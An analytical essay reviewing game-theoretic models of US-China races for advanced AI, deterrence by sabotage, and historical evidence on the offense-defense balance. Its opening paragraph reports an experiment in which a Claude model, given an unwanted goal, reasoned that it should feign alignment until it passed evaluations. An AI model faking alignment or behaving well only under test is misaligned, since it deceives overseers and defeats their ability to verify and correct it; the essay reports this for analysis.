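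Verification would be difficult in both directions. People can run copies of an AI through thousands of tests, which no government can do with a rival's leaders. But a strategic AI may recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave a version of its model Claude an unwanted goal to see whether the model would hide it. The model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. The experiment shows that good behavior in tests can be misleading, but not how often AIs acquire such goals without anyone intending it.

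AIs would have at least as much reason to doubt people. A company might keep a promise only until it had a better model to replace the AI, and a later government could repeal any law that protected the AI.

It is also unclear who could agree on behalf of humanity. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose war over a deal that would benefit its country as a whole, if fighting improves its chances of staying in power. A company that would lose control of its AI under a settlement could have a similar reason to reject one. Some of the AIs might also refuse a deal that others had accepted.

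None of these obstacles makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Two sides with poor information may still happen to agree on a deal. A model with private information should therefore produce a probability of war. A modeler who claims that war is inevitable needs to show that no deal would hold even if both sides knew everything about each other.

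## Applying the assumption to states racing for advanced AI

Depending on the model, "attack" in a race between states can mean speeding up development, deploying a system before anyone knows it is safe, or sabotaging or bombing the rival's project. Assumptions about offense can therefore affect the race in two ways. If a finished system would let its owner dominate the other state, both states have a reason to race. If an unfinished system is easy to destroy, that can discourage a state from racing but can also tempt its rival to strike.

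The players are usually the United States and China. The prize is either AGI or artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### A game of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the two countries. Both would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

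A prisoner's dilemma requires T to exceed R and P to exceed S. Suppose, as an invented example, that each state gets 10 if neither sabotages. Each act of sabotage reduces both states' payoffs by 2 through lost growth and shifts an advantage worth x from the victim to the saboteur. Then R is 10, T is 8 + x, S is 8 − x and P is 6. Both inequalities hold when x is above 2, and neither holds when x is below 2. In this example, sabotage produces Root's result only if the saboteur gains more from the advantage than it loses in growth.

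Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough. Each addition makes competition stronger and the situation less stable. In the example, a wonder weapon would raise x, because a lead in AI would be worth more.

The result for repetition is more surprising, since repetition usually helps players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition can do harm, for example, by making a lead last. If sabotage brings a one-time loss of 2 and an advantage of 1 per round, it is not worthwhile when the game ends after one round, but it is when the victim stays behind for three. A modeler who adds rounds therefore has to decide whether the victim recovers between them.

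Finally, Root adds accumulating risks that both countries share, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could create conditions for cooperation. Another recent model supports nearly the opposite conclusion about shared risk.

### Why a shared catastrophe might not deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that fear of a disaster will not slow a race for AGI, however bad the disaster would be. He explains this by comparing the race with a nuclear standoff.

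In the nuclear case, a state considers a first strike that costs I to carry out. With probability π the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and victory is worth V. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and the attacker loses D. If the state waits, the status quo continues, which Tan values at 0. Striking is therefore worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is above zero, which means that V must exceed

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

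With I = 10 and D = 1,000, V* is about 122 if the strike has a 90 percent chance of success (π = 0.9) and 9,100 if it has a 10 percent chance. Second-strike forces deter by lowering π. More destructive retaliation also deters. Doubling D to 2,000 raises the two thresholds to about 233 and 18,100.

In the AGI race, two states choose when to deploy, and the game ends when one of them does. Now π is the probability that the AGI is aligned with its developer's aims, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is aligned, the leader gets V and the follower gets nothing. If it is not, both states lose D. The payoffs are

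leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, which is about 11 at π = 0.9 and 100 at π = 0.1, whatever the value of D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

A state that deployed only when it expected to gain would still wait until V reached 122 or 9100, as in the nuclear case. At π = 0.9, then, states deploy at any V between 11 and 122 although they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the suicide region. It widens as D grows, because D raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one alone. (His condition for the region to exist contains V, which should have canceled. When the follower gets nothing, the region exists whenever D is above zero and π is below 1.)

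Tan attributes the difference between the two cases to the absence of a second strike, since an aligned AGI would give the leader complete dominance. But the formula for the upper limit of the suicide region is the same in both cases, while the value of waiting differs. Tan assumes that if one state holds back, nothing happens in the nuclear case, but in the AGI case the other state deploys and runs the same risk of catastrophe.

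To test how much depends on this, let r be the probability that the rival deploys if this state waits. Waiting is then worth −r(1 − π)D, and deploying is better only if

V > [I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D] / π.

This formula gives Tan's threshold for the AGI race when r = 1 and his nuclear threshold when r = 0. D cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy. The figures below use V = 100, I = 10 and π = 0.9.

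| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys | Deploy if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | −20 | −100 | 20% |
| 2000 | −120 | −200 | 60% |
| 10,000 | −920 | −1000 | 92% |

Both states do best if neither deploys, which gives each a payoff of 0, but each would rather deploy first than second. This is an assurance game, in which a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier because a state must be more certain that its rival will deploy before deploying makes sense. Tan's prediction that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race therefore holds only if each state remains sure that the other will deploy regardless.

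Tan anticipates part of this. He contrasts his model with an earlier one from RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. He says their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his starts with the race underway and takes the rival's acceleration as given. That may describe a real race, but it means the model largely assumes that deterrence will fail. Tan also accepts that a state could safely return to the higher threshold if monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time. But he warns that monitoring could backfire near the end of the race, when a state that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system.

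The result holds even if the first-mover advantage is considerably weaker, as long as the rival is certain to deploy. If the follower receives a share f of the prize, the threshold for racing becomes I/[(1 − 2f)π]. At f = 0.5 there is no reason to go first, but with I = 10, D = 1000 and π = 0.9, the suicide region disappears only when f reaches about 0.48.

The threshold for deploying first is more sensitive to beliefs about safety. If a state thinks its own AGI has a 90 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 89 percent, it would deploy first even if the AGI were worth nothing, because at D = 1000 the one-point difference is worth 10, enough to cover the cost of deployment. In this case, a higher D speeds up the race. If the state instead thinks the rival's AGI has a 95 percent chance of being aligned, its threshold rises from 11 to about 67, and a higher D slows the race. Tan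 considers only the case in which each side trusts itself more, and he cites AI company leaders who justify their haste this way.

### Models in which restraint is rational

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that the first state with ASI would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Most arguments that the United States should race rest on these two premises. They say the advantage would be decisive only if ASI improved military power too suddenly for rivals to keep up and also defeated their nuclear deterrents.

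They argue that these premises make racing self-defeating. A rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centers and chip factories before the ASI was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger the state that built it if that state lost control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

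Katzke and Futerman therefore model the race as an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their printed table gives 0 to that state and 2 to the one that holds back. With those payoffs, each state would do better to hold back whatever the other did, so there would be no problem of trust. The explanation in their text requires the reverse, with 2 for the state that races (T) and 0 for the one that holds back (S). With the payoffs corrected this way, the formula for fear of attack implies that a state should race only if it thinks the other is more than 89 percent likely to race.

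In a second example from the same paper, restraint is much more fragile. The United States believes that it has a 90 percent chance of controlling an ASI, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if the United States does not. It regards losing control and falling under Chinese dominance as equally bad. Building the ASI carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20 percent risk, so the United States builds. If its other estimates and values stay the same, it races whenever it thinks the chance of a Chinese ASI is above 10 percent.

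The example leaves out the risks of war and of a domestic takeover, which the rest of the paper's argument covers. If racing also carried a 30 percent chance of a ruinous war, for instance, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall to 63 percent, and the threshold would rise to 37 percent. How much trust the two states need therefore depends on dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe but do not estimate.

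They also say that the wider the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing, the less reliable verification has to be, but this does not follow. If R stays at 10 and P at 1, but T is 9 and S is −9, the gap is the same, yet a state should now race if it thinks the other is more than 9 percent likely to do so. A decisive advantage could well push the payoffs that way, since it makes winning alone more attractive and losing more dangerous. Restraint is stable only if the dangers of racing alone keep T well below R.

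Katzke and Futerman think the case for racing fails without the decisive advantage, because other states could develop similar systems and stay roughly level. Their case for restraint therefore does not depend on a strong offense, although their warning about attacks on data centers does.

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control must be before pausing makes sense. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if the other wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its artificial superintelligence, both states get −C. The winner loses control 15 percent of the time if it raced and never if it paused.

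Racing improves a state's odds of winning. If the two are equally capable and the model's uncertainty parameter, σ, is 0.1, a state that races against one that pauses wins about 82 percent of the time. With W = 1, so that the loser gets nothing, the four payoffs are approximately

T = 0.69 − 0.12C, R = 0.5, P = 0.425 − 0.15C, S = 0.18 − 0.12C.

When C is below about 1.6, racing is the dominant strategy and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is an assurance game. Above 8.9, pausing is dominant. Both thresholds fall as the winner's advantage shrinks.

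| Winner's advantage (W) | Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if C is at least | Restraint is dominant if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 0 | Any cost | Any cost |

Let W be the advantage of winning over losing. If W is zero, no state in this model has a reason to race, even if a loss of control would do little harm.

A gap in capability can make it more or less likely that both states pause, depending on the cost C. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. At C = 2, the leader pauses whatever the other does, but the laggard races because it has little chance of winning otherwise. At C = 4, both pause. Equally matched states would be in an assurance game at either value of C.

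Several features of the model affect how far these numbers apply to a real moratorium. In the model, a state that pauses slows down but stays in the race, and one of the two states always builds ASI eventually. R is therefore the value of a slow, safe race. It would be higher if both states preferred the present balance of power to an even chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but in their formulas it only makes the winner harder to predict. The results also depend on the 15 percent risk, which they base on surveys of researchers. If the risk were 5 percent, C would have to reach about 2.9, instead of 1.6, before mutual restraint could last between equally matched states with W = 1.

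Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimate of C is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new national AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show whether a government thinks losing control would be one and a half times as bad as winning is good, or nine times as bad, and the model's results differ greatly between those two values.

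### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In the two models of restraint, a state can only answer a rival that races by racing too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a different answer, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade its training runs or, at the extreme, destroy its data centers. Because every state expects this, none makes the bid.

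Under MAIM, the ease of attack is supposed to keep the peace, whereas both countries would like to avoid the mutual sabotage in Root. The difference comes from the order of moves. In Root's opening game both countries choose at the same time, but under MAIM a state sabotages its rival in response to a particular act, so the rival can avoid sabotage by not committing that act.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the argument into steps: if China fears that an American ASI would disempower it, China will sabotage the project, and the United States will back down to avoid a world war. The paper also separates two conclusions that readers had confused. One is a prediction that the threat of sabotage will stop the United States from building ASI alone, and the other is a recommendation that both countries advance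 slowly together under that threat. Hendrycks and colleagues defend both, since they think MAIM already describes the default situation and want to make it more stable.

An invented game illustrates the conditions under which the prediction holds. The status quo is worth 50 to each country. If the United States completes an ASI, it gets 100 and China gets 0. Successful sabotage leaves each country with 40. Any sabotage, successful or not, has a 10 percent chance of starting a war, which is worth −100 to each.

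| Chance that sabotage works | China's reply to a bid for ASI | What the United States does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 28% | Does nothing | Makes the bid |
| 28% to 56% | Sabotages | Makes the bid anyway |
| Above 56% | Sabotages | Holds back |

MAIM keeps the peace only in the last row. In the middle row, sabotage works well enough for China to try it but not well enough to stop the United States, so the threat adds a risk of war without preventing the race. Making AI projects somewhat harder to attack could therefore move two countries from a stable situation to a dangerous one. Making them much harder to attack would remove the risk of sabotage but leave the United States free to race.

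The chance that sabotage leads to war matters as much as the chance that it succeeds. If the chance of war were above about 29 percent, China would not sabotage the project even if success were certain, because it would lose more from the risk of war than it would gain from the sabotage. The United States could then ignore the threat of sabotage.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes a similar objection. It argues that the threat is not credible because neither country has adequate means of carrying it out short of nuclear weapons. A state that could stop its rival only by starting a nuclear war would probably not try. The essay is by a co-author of RAND's commentary on the proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

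Hendrycks and colleagues treat attacks on physical facilities as a last resort, after less violent measures such as covert sabotage. In the game above, this order lowers the chance of war and makes the threat easier to believe, but only as long as the milder measures do enough damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think better surveillance and stronger computer security could make covert sabotage infeasible. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

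They accept that deterrence could prevent a race and the harms that come with it, but they doubt that it could halt progress permanently, since a state might keep developing less advanced systems. MAIM would then delay progress, and its value would depend on how the two countries used the extra time.

A state also has to recognize a bid for dominance. If it mistakes an ordinary commercial project for such a bid, it may sabotage a rival that had kept to the rules. If it expects to notice a real bid too late, it may sabotage early to be safe. In either case, holding back no longer protects the rival from sabotage, and the game begins to resemble Root's.

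### Would a state attack a rival's AI program?

The threat behind MAIM and the danger described in *The Manhattan Trap* both require a government willing to strike a nuclear-armed rival over a computing project. (Katzke and Futerman call such strikes preemptive, but by the definitions used here they are preventive.)

Katzke and Futerman give a plausible account of how such an attack might happen. A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might decide that a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centers would stay limited, because both sides would want to avoid nuclear war. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly fought the leader. This shows that players find the reasoning natural, but they weren't risking their own cities, as real leaders would be.

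*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to end a rival's program. Bombing the data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so these doubts are not independent of that paper's objections to MAIM.

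However, they add that a state might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis to stop a change in the balance of power. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AIs were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

Powell's condition for preventive war helps clarify the disagreement. A declining state attacks if war would destroy less than Δ/(1 + Δ) of everything in dispute, where Δ is the rise in its rival's chance of winning. Suppose two states are evenly matched and AGI would make the rival certain to win, so that Δ is 0.5. The declining state would then attack if the expected destruction was below a third. If a limited strike would destroy 5 percent and a nuclear war 90 percent, its leaders would attack if they thought the chance of nuclear escalation was below about 33 percent.

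If they thought it only 10 percent likely that AGI would have this effect, the expected Δ would be 0.05. They would then accept destruction of no more than 4.8 percent, so they would reject even a strike that was certain to stay limited. The calculation may overstate the benefit of attacking, because it assumes that an attack settles the whole contest, when losing some data centers might only delay the rival. But it shows that skepticism about AGI can prevent an attack that the fear of nuclear war alone would not.

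RAND's work on the subject suggests the same. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that would make a state more or less likely to launch a preventive attack. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the study under its later title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It also notes that experts face an awkward choice, because explaining to leaders how much AI could change the world might give them a reason to attack.

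Leaders may also disagree about what AGI would do. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that capability tests are imprecise, so two governments could assess the same system and reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that even ASI could overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures. A government that agreed with him would have little reason to strike first. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the two countries' relationship more stable.

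A report from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that if China came close to AGI first, the United States should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on the data centers that train and run the Chinese system. Data centers are vulnerable to conventional weapons, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But neither of the countries it bombed has nuclear weapons, so the bombing is weak evidence about whether China or the United States would attack the other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper, favors putting more effort into withstanding a rival's breakthrough than into winning the race or slowing it.

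An AI race could also lead to war without anyone deciding to attack an AI program. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States were at odds over the island long before they competed over AI. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. A model in which the only hostile move is a strike on data centers would not account for this danger.

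## Judging from evidence whether offense has the advantage

To estimate how strong offense is, a modeler needs a measurable definition. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio means a stronger defense. If the defender has spent $1 billion and an attacker would need to spend $3 billion, the ratio is 3 to 1.

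### Turning the definition into a number

Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) uses a similar measure and adds another, the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources. This is close to the success probability *a* in the earlier formula. Converting one measure into the other requires an assumption about how the attacker's chance of winning changes with spending. Under Bressler and colleagues' formula, an attacker that must outspend the defender 3 to 1 for an even chance would win 25 percent of the time at equal spending.

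The historical literature offers little support for the values of *a* above 0.8 that the published human-AI result requires. Van Evera writes that conquering is almost never easier than defending, and he calls a period "offense dominant" if conquest was merely easier than usual. His periods of offense dominance are therefore not evidence that *a* exceeds 0.5.

Military planners often say that an attacker needs three times the defender's forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe explain that this rule applies to the place where the attacker tries to break through. An attacker with the smaller army can outnumber the defender 3 to 1 at one point on a long border, so the rule doesn't predict who will win a whole war.

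Critics such as Levy and Keir Lieber object that there may be no single balance to measure, because the balance changes with the weapon, the terrain, the attacker's aim and the opponent. Israel is small and has much of its industry near exposed borders, while oceans protect the United States, so the same tanks would give an invader very different prospects in the two countries. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this objection and write of "an" offense-defense balance, which is always specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors.

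In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda ask the narrower question of whether drones would help Taiwan defend itself against China. They judge this by cost, territorial goals, and how well each side uses its forces. They conclude that drones could help by increasing the invader's losses and disrupting its supplies, but only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them during a war, and adapt its military doctrine. A model of a particular conflict needs this kind of conditional answer about a specific pair of opponents.

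Another objection is that clever commanders can make almost any technology work for attack. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, replies that this confuses the offense-defense balance with the balance of power. In the usual example, Germany learned to use tanks before its neighbors did and overran France in 1940. But in the 1970s and 1980s, when both NATO and the Warsaw Pact had mastered tanks, analysts thought the defense had the advantage on the front between them. So tanks may have made Germany stronger in 1940 without making attack easier than defense for armies that used them equally well.

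For this reason, Glaser and Kaufmann assume that both sides use a technology as well as possible when they assess it. Fearon thinks the right assumption depends on the purpose. An analyst should assume the best use of a technology when judging what it makes possible, but should use governments' actual plans and their beliefs about those plans when predicting what they will do.

Fearon also proposes measuring the balance from how wars are fought. When opponents are equally matched, long wars of attrition with few decisive battles indicate that defense has the advantage, while short, decisive wars indicate that offense does. This method avoids having to classify every weapon, but it can't be used for a kind of war that nobody has fought. It may also mislead because governments choose which wars to start, so the wars that happen may be the ones in which attack looked unusually promising.

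### Historical tests

Van Evera tested in three cases whether war is more common when conquest is easy, or when leaders think it is: Europe since 1789, ancient China, and the United States since 1789. For Europe, he combined military conditions with diplomatic ones, such as whether Britain was willing to help the victims of aggression. His ratings for the great powers are as follows.

| Period | Actual balance favored | Leaders thought it favored | War among great powers |
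|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1815–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

He concludes that war followed the actual balance loosely and the perceived balance very closely. But the two columns differ in only one row, 1890–1918, so the finding that beliefs matter more than reality depends on that one period. He also estimated the ratings himself, knowing when the wars had occurred. He calls the data "rather sketchy", though he thinks they would have to be very different to reverse the result.

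Fearon objects to including diplomacy in the offense-defense balance. When Britain promises to help whichever country is attacked, aggression becomes harder, but saying that such promises cause peace comes close to saying that states that try to avoid war have fewer wars. He thinks nearly all the explanatory power in Van Evera's account of the nineteenth century comes from diplomacy. In Van Evera's separate ratings of military conditions, defenders had the advantage in five of the eight periods, and the amount of war in those five ranged from low to high. A modeler can avoid this problem by representing allies as extra players instead of counting them as part of the strength of offense.

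Using his own measure, Fearon reached almost the opposite conclusion. Between 1648 and 1789, European wars were frequent, often lasted for years, and consisted largely of attrition, which suggests that defense had the advantage. Between 1815 and 1914, they were rarer, shorter and more decisive. War was therefore less common when offense was stronger. His explanation is that a ruler can lose his throne in a decisive war but usually not in a war of attrition near the border.

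Van Evera accepts that strong offense could be a reason for caution, but says that history offers very few examples of leaders who thought so. He and Fearon also disagree about the facts. Van Evera gives defenders the advantage for most of the years from 1815 to 1890, partly because he thinks the mass armies of the Napoleonic Wars disappeared. Fearon emphasizes that leaders after those wars knew what such armies could do. Because specialists can rate the same period so differently, the correlation between offense and war depends heavily on who does the rating.

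Fearon did find two facts that support the usual theory. The great powers have not fought each other directly on a large scale since they acquired nuclear weapons, which favor defense if both sides can retaliate. Distance also favors defense, and states that share a border have fought each other much more often than states that don't. However, neighbors also have more to quarrel about, so their wars are not clear evidence about the balance.

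The Chinese case covers 722 to 221 BCE. Before about 550 BCE, defenders often won. Mass infantry then replaced chariots, armies grew until they could bypass border forts, and better siege engines made the forts easier to take. War became almost constant and far more brutal. The number of independent states fell from about two hundred to seven and finally to one. Van Evera treats this fall as a measure of how strong offense had become, but many years of war would also reduce the number of states, whatever caused the wars. He considers the test weak because so little is known about the period's politics.

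The United States, which had secure borders, fought other great powers three times in two centuries. Britain, France, Russia and Germany (counting Prussia) averaged five such wars by Van Evera's count. He accepts that American democracy or the lack of great-power neighbors could also explain the difference.

Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, used statistics instead of case studies. They tested whether shifts in the offense-defense balance affected the number of wars and militarized disputes, using event-count models, which estimate how the number of events in each period varies with other conditions. They also tested whether these shifts explained conflict better than other theories did. The results cast doubt on offense-defense theory and gave important support to other explanations.

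This is evidence against a strong general claim, but it does not refute the payoff arguments. Gortzak and colleagues studied the international system as a whole, whereas a game concerns two opponents, who may face a different balance. A weak correlation can also mean that the balance was measured badly. The result does undermine any argument that infers directly from an offensive advantage that war is likely and cites history as proof.

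### How often states attack from fear

Counts of preemptive wars are more direct evidence of how often the fear of being struck first causes war. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) found that only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. If fear of an imminent attack often caused war by itself, more of the 67 should have been preemptive.

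*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) examined 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 and estimated that 29 percent, or about 23 wars, were preemptive or preventive. Different coding rules gave a range of 19 to 33 percent. This share is much higher than Reiter's, but it covers a broader category. Lindley could not separate the two types because his databases don't record how close the feared attack was. If Reiter's count is right, most of these wars must have been preventive.

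Lindley looked for states that were satisfied with existing arrangements but attacked a state that wanted to change them. Such a state may have other reasons to attack, including a promise to an ally. A dissatisfied state can attack because it fears decline, as Germany partly did in 1914. The 29 percent is therefore a rough guide, but it suggests that a model of conflict between states should include the preventive motive as well as the fear of surprise.

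Neither count includes wars that fear nearly caused. Governments that recognize the danger of a first strike may avoid war by protecting their forces or behaving more carefully in a crisis.

Lindley also reports that the states that started wars won 73 percent of them in the 1800s but only 33 percent after 1945. These win rates are unreliable estimates of *a* because they depend on the strength of the attacker as well as the strength of offense, and attackers don't choose their targets at random. States that attacked to change the status quo had at least twice the power of their victims, while those that attacked preemptively or preventively had less than half.

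Lindley and a colleague assumed that states start wars expecting to win, so they interpreted the failures as miscalculation. Some may instead have been deliberate gambles by governments that expected to do even worse by waiting. But a success rate of one in three is at least a reason not to assume that leaders who attack have judged their chances correctly.

### The cult of the offensive

The best-known case of misjudging whether offense has the advantage is Europe before 1914. Military conditions increasingly favored the defender, but Van Evera describes a "cult of the offensive" among European armies, which persuaded civilian leaders and the public that a decisive attack would quickly win the next war. France adopted a highly offensive war plan in 1913, and Russia adopted one in 1914.

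The belief that offense had the advantage affected diplomacy as well as war plans. Britain and France found it hard to insist that Russia act only in defense, because Russia planned to defend itself by attacking and they could not risk its defeat. German leaders took the prospect of British help for France less seriously because they expected to overrun France before that help could arrive. The belief also contributed to the rush to mobilize in July 1914 and to German and Austrian fears of decline.

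The war showed how wrong some of these fears were. Austria-Hungary had thought it was close to collapse, but it held out for four years against a powerful coalition.

The earlier formula can show how much both sides lose from such an error. Suppose two governments believe that *a* is 0.9 when it is really 0.3, and that the first set of damages applies. Each thinks it would get 4500 by attacking an opponent that waits and only 500 if it were attacked while waiting. Attacking looks dominant, so both attack and each gets 1000. At the true value, an unopposed attack yields only 1500 and waiting is dominant, so with correct beliefs both would have waited and received 3000 each.

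States had made the same mistake before 1914. At the start of the war of 1792, Austria, Prussia and revolutionary France each thought the other side would collapse quickly. One Prussian leader told his officers, "Do not buy too many horses, the comedy will not last long." The fighting continued, with interruptions, until 1815.

Leaders can also underestimate offense. In the late 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union did not appreciate what Germany's combination of tanks and infantry could do. Van Evera thinks this made them less likely to strike early out of fear, but also less willing to unite against Hitler, which made his conquests easier. Correcting an exaggerated belief in offense removes a cause of war, but convincing everyone that defense is stronger than it is can make aggression easier.

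Fearon warns against relying too much on 1914. Scholars developed many of their ideas about offense by studying the First World War and then tested them mainly on the same war. The case shows that mistakenly believing offense has the advantage can contribute to war, but not how often it does.

### When more investment helps the attacker and then the defender

A cost ratio can change even if neither side invents anything. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when both sides invest more. They describe an attack with a contest success function, a formula that calculates the attacker's expected success from how much each side invests. Success may mean the chance of winning, the territory taken, or any other result the attacker wants.

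One of their examples concerns software flaws that let an intruder into a computer system. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it too. Suppose the software contains N flaws, the two sides search independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, and neither exceeds N, the attacker can expect to have

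A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. The first term is the number it finds, and the fraction is the share that the defender has missed.

With ten flaws and an effort of 2 on each side, the attacker and the defender each find two. The defender has found a fifth of all the flaws, so on average 1.6 of the attacker's two remain usable. The table gives the results at higher levels of effort.

| Effort by each side | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Effort the attacker would need to expect one usable flaw |
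|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | No effort is enough |

At first, more searching helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, because few flaws are left that only the attacker knows about. The last column shows this as the ratio of the effort the attacker needs to the defender's effort. The ratio is about 63 percent when the defender's effort is 2 and 40 percent when it is 5. When the defender's effort is 9, the attacker needs an effort of 10.

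Ground invasions follow the same pattern in their model. An attacker can mass its troops at a few places, while the defender has to cover the whole front. In an example with ten possible points of attack, the attacker needs a 2-to-1 advantage at each point, and neither side can place more than one unit of troops at any point. If each army has two units, the attacker gets 1.2 units through. If each has four, 0.8 units get through. If each has five, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker cannot send more than one unit against it.

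The Normandy landings of 1944 show why gaps in a defense matter. The Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, so German forces had to spread thinly across many beaches. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have held every likely landing site more easily.

The result holds only if the defender can cover every route of attack and wins wherever its coverage is complete. They think defense against drone swarms may meet these conditions but missile defense probably does not. A modeler who expects AI to produce many more weapons on both sides therefore needs to consider the kind of weapon before judging whether offense or defense will gain.

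Their software model also assumes that no new flaws appear. If programmers keep adding flaws faster than the defender finds them, the defender may never reach the point where more investment helps it. But if automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws more often than human searches did, the defender benefits.

The number of usable flaws may also be the wrong measure of the attacker's success. Suppose one usable flaw is enough to get in, and each side finds each flaw independently. The attacker then has at least one usable flaw about 82 percent of the time when each side's effort is 2, 94 percent when it is 5, and 82 percent again when it is 8. At 9, the defender finds nine flaws in ten, but the attacker still has a 61 percent chance. As effort rises further, defense eventually wins, but only once the defender has found nearly every flaw.

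### AI and cyber conflict

But getting past one defense may not be enough. If an attacker had to pass three independent layers and had an 82 percent chance at each, it would get through all three only about 55 percent of the time. Some writers say that an attacker needs just one success, while others say that it must penetrate every defense. Both can be right about different parts of the same attack.

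*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) includes both arguments in a table of nine claimed advantages for each side, collected from earlier writing. The entries in each row are not matched pairs.

| Claimed advantages for defense | Claimed advantages for offense |
|---|---|
| Defenders shape the systems in which the conflict takes place | One success may be enough |
| They can make their systems resilient | Attackers choose whom to strike |
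| They can observe their own networks | They choose when to strike |
| They can supply resources locally | They choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through every defense | Targets are easy to find |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defenders must keep their systems reliable |
| An attack takes time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| An attack risks escalation | Some weaknesses recur in a regular pattern |
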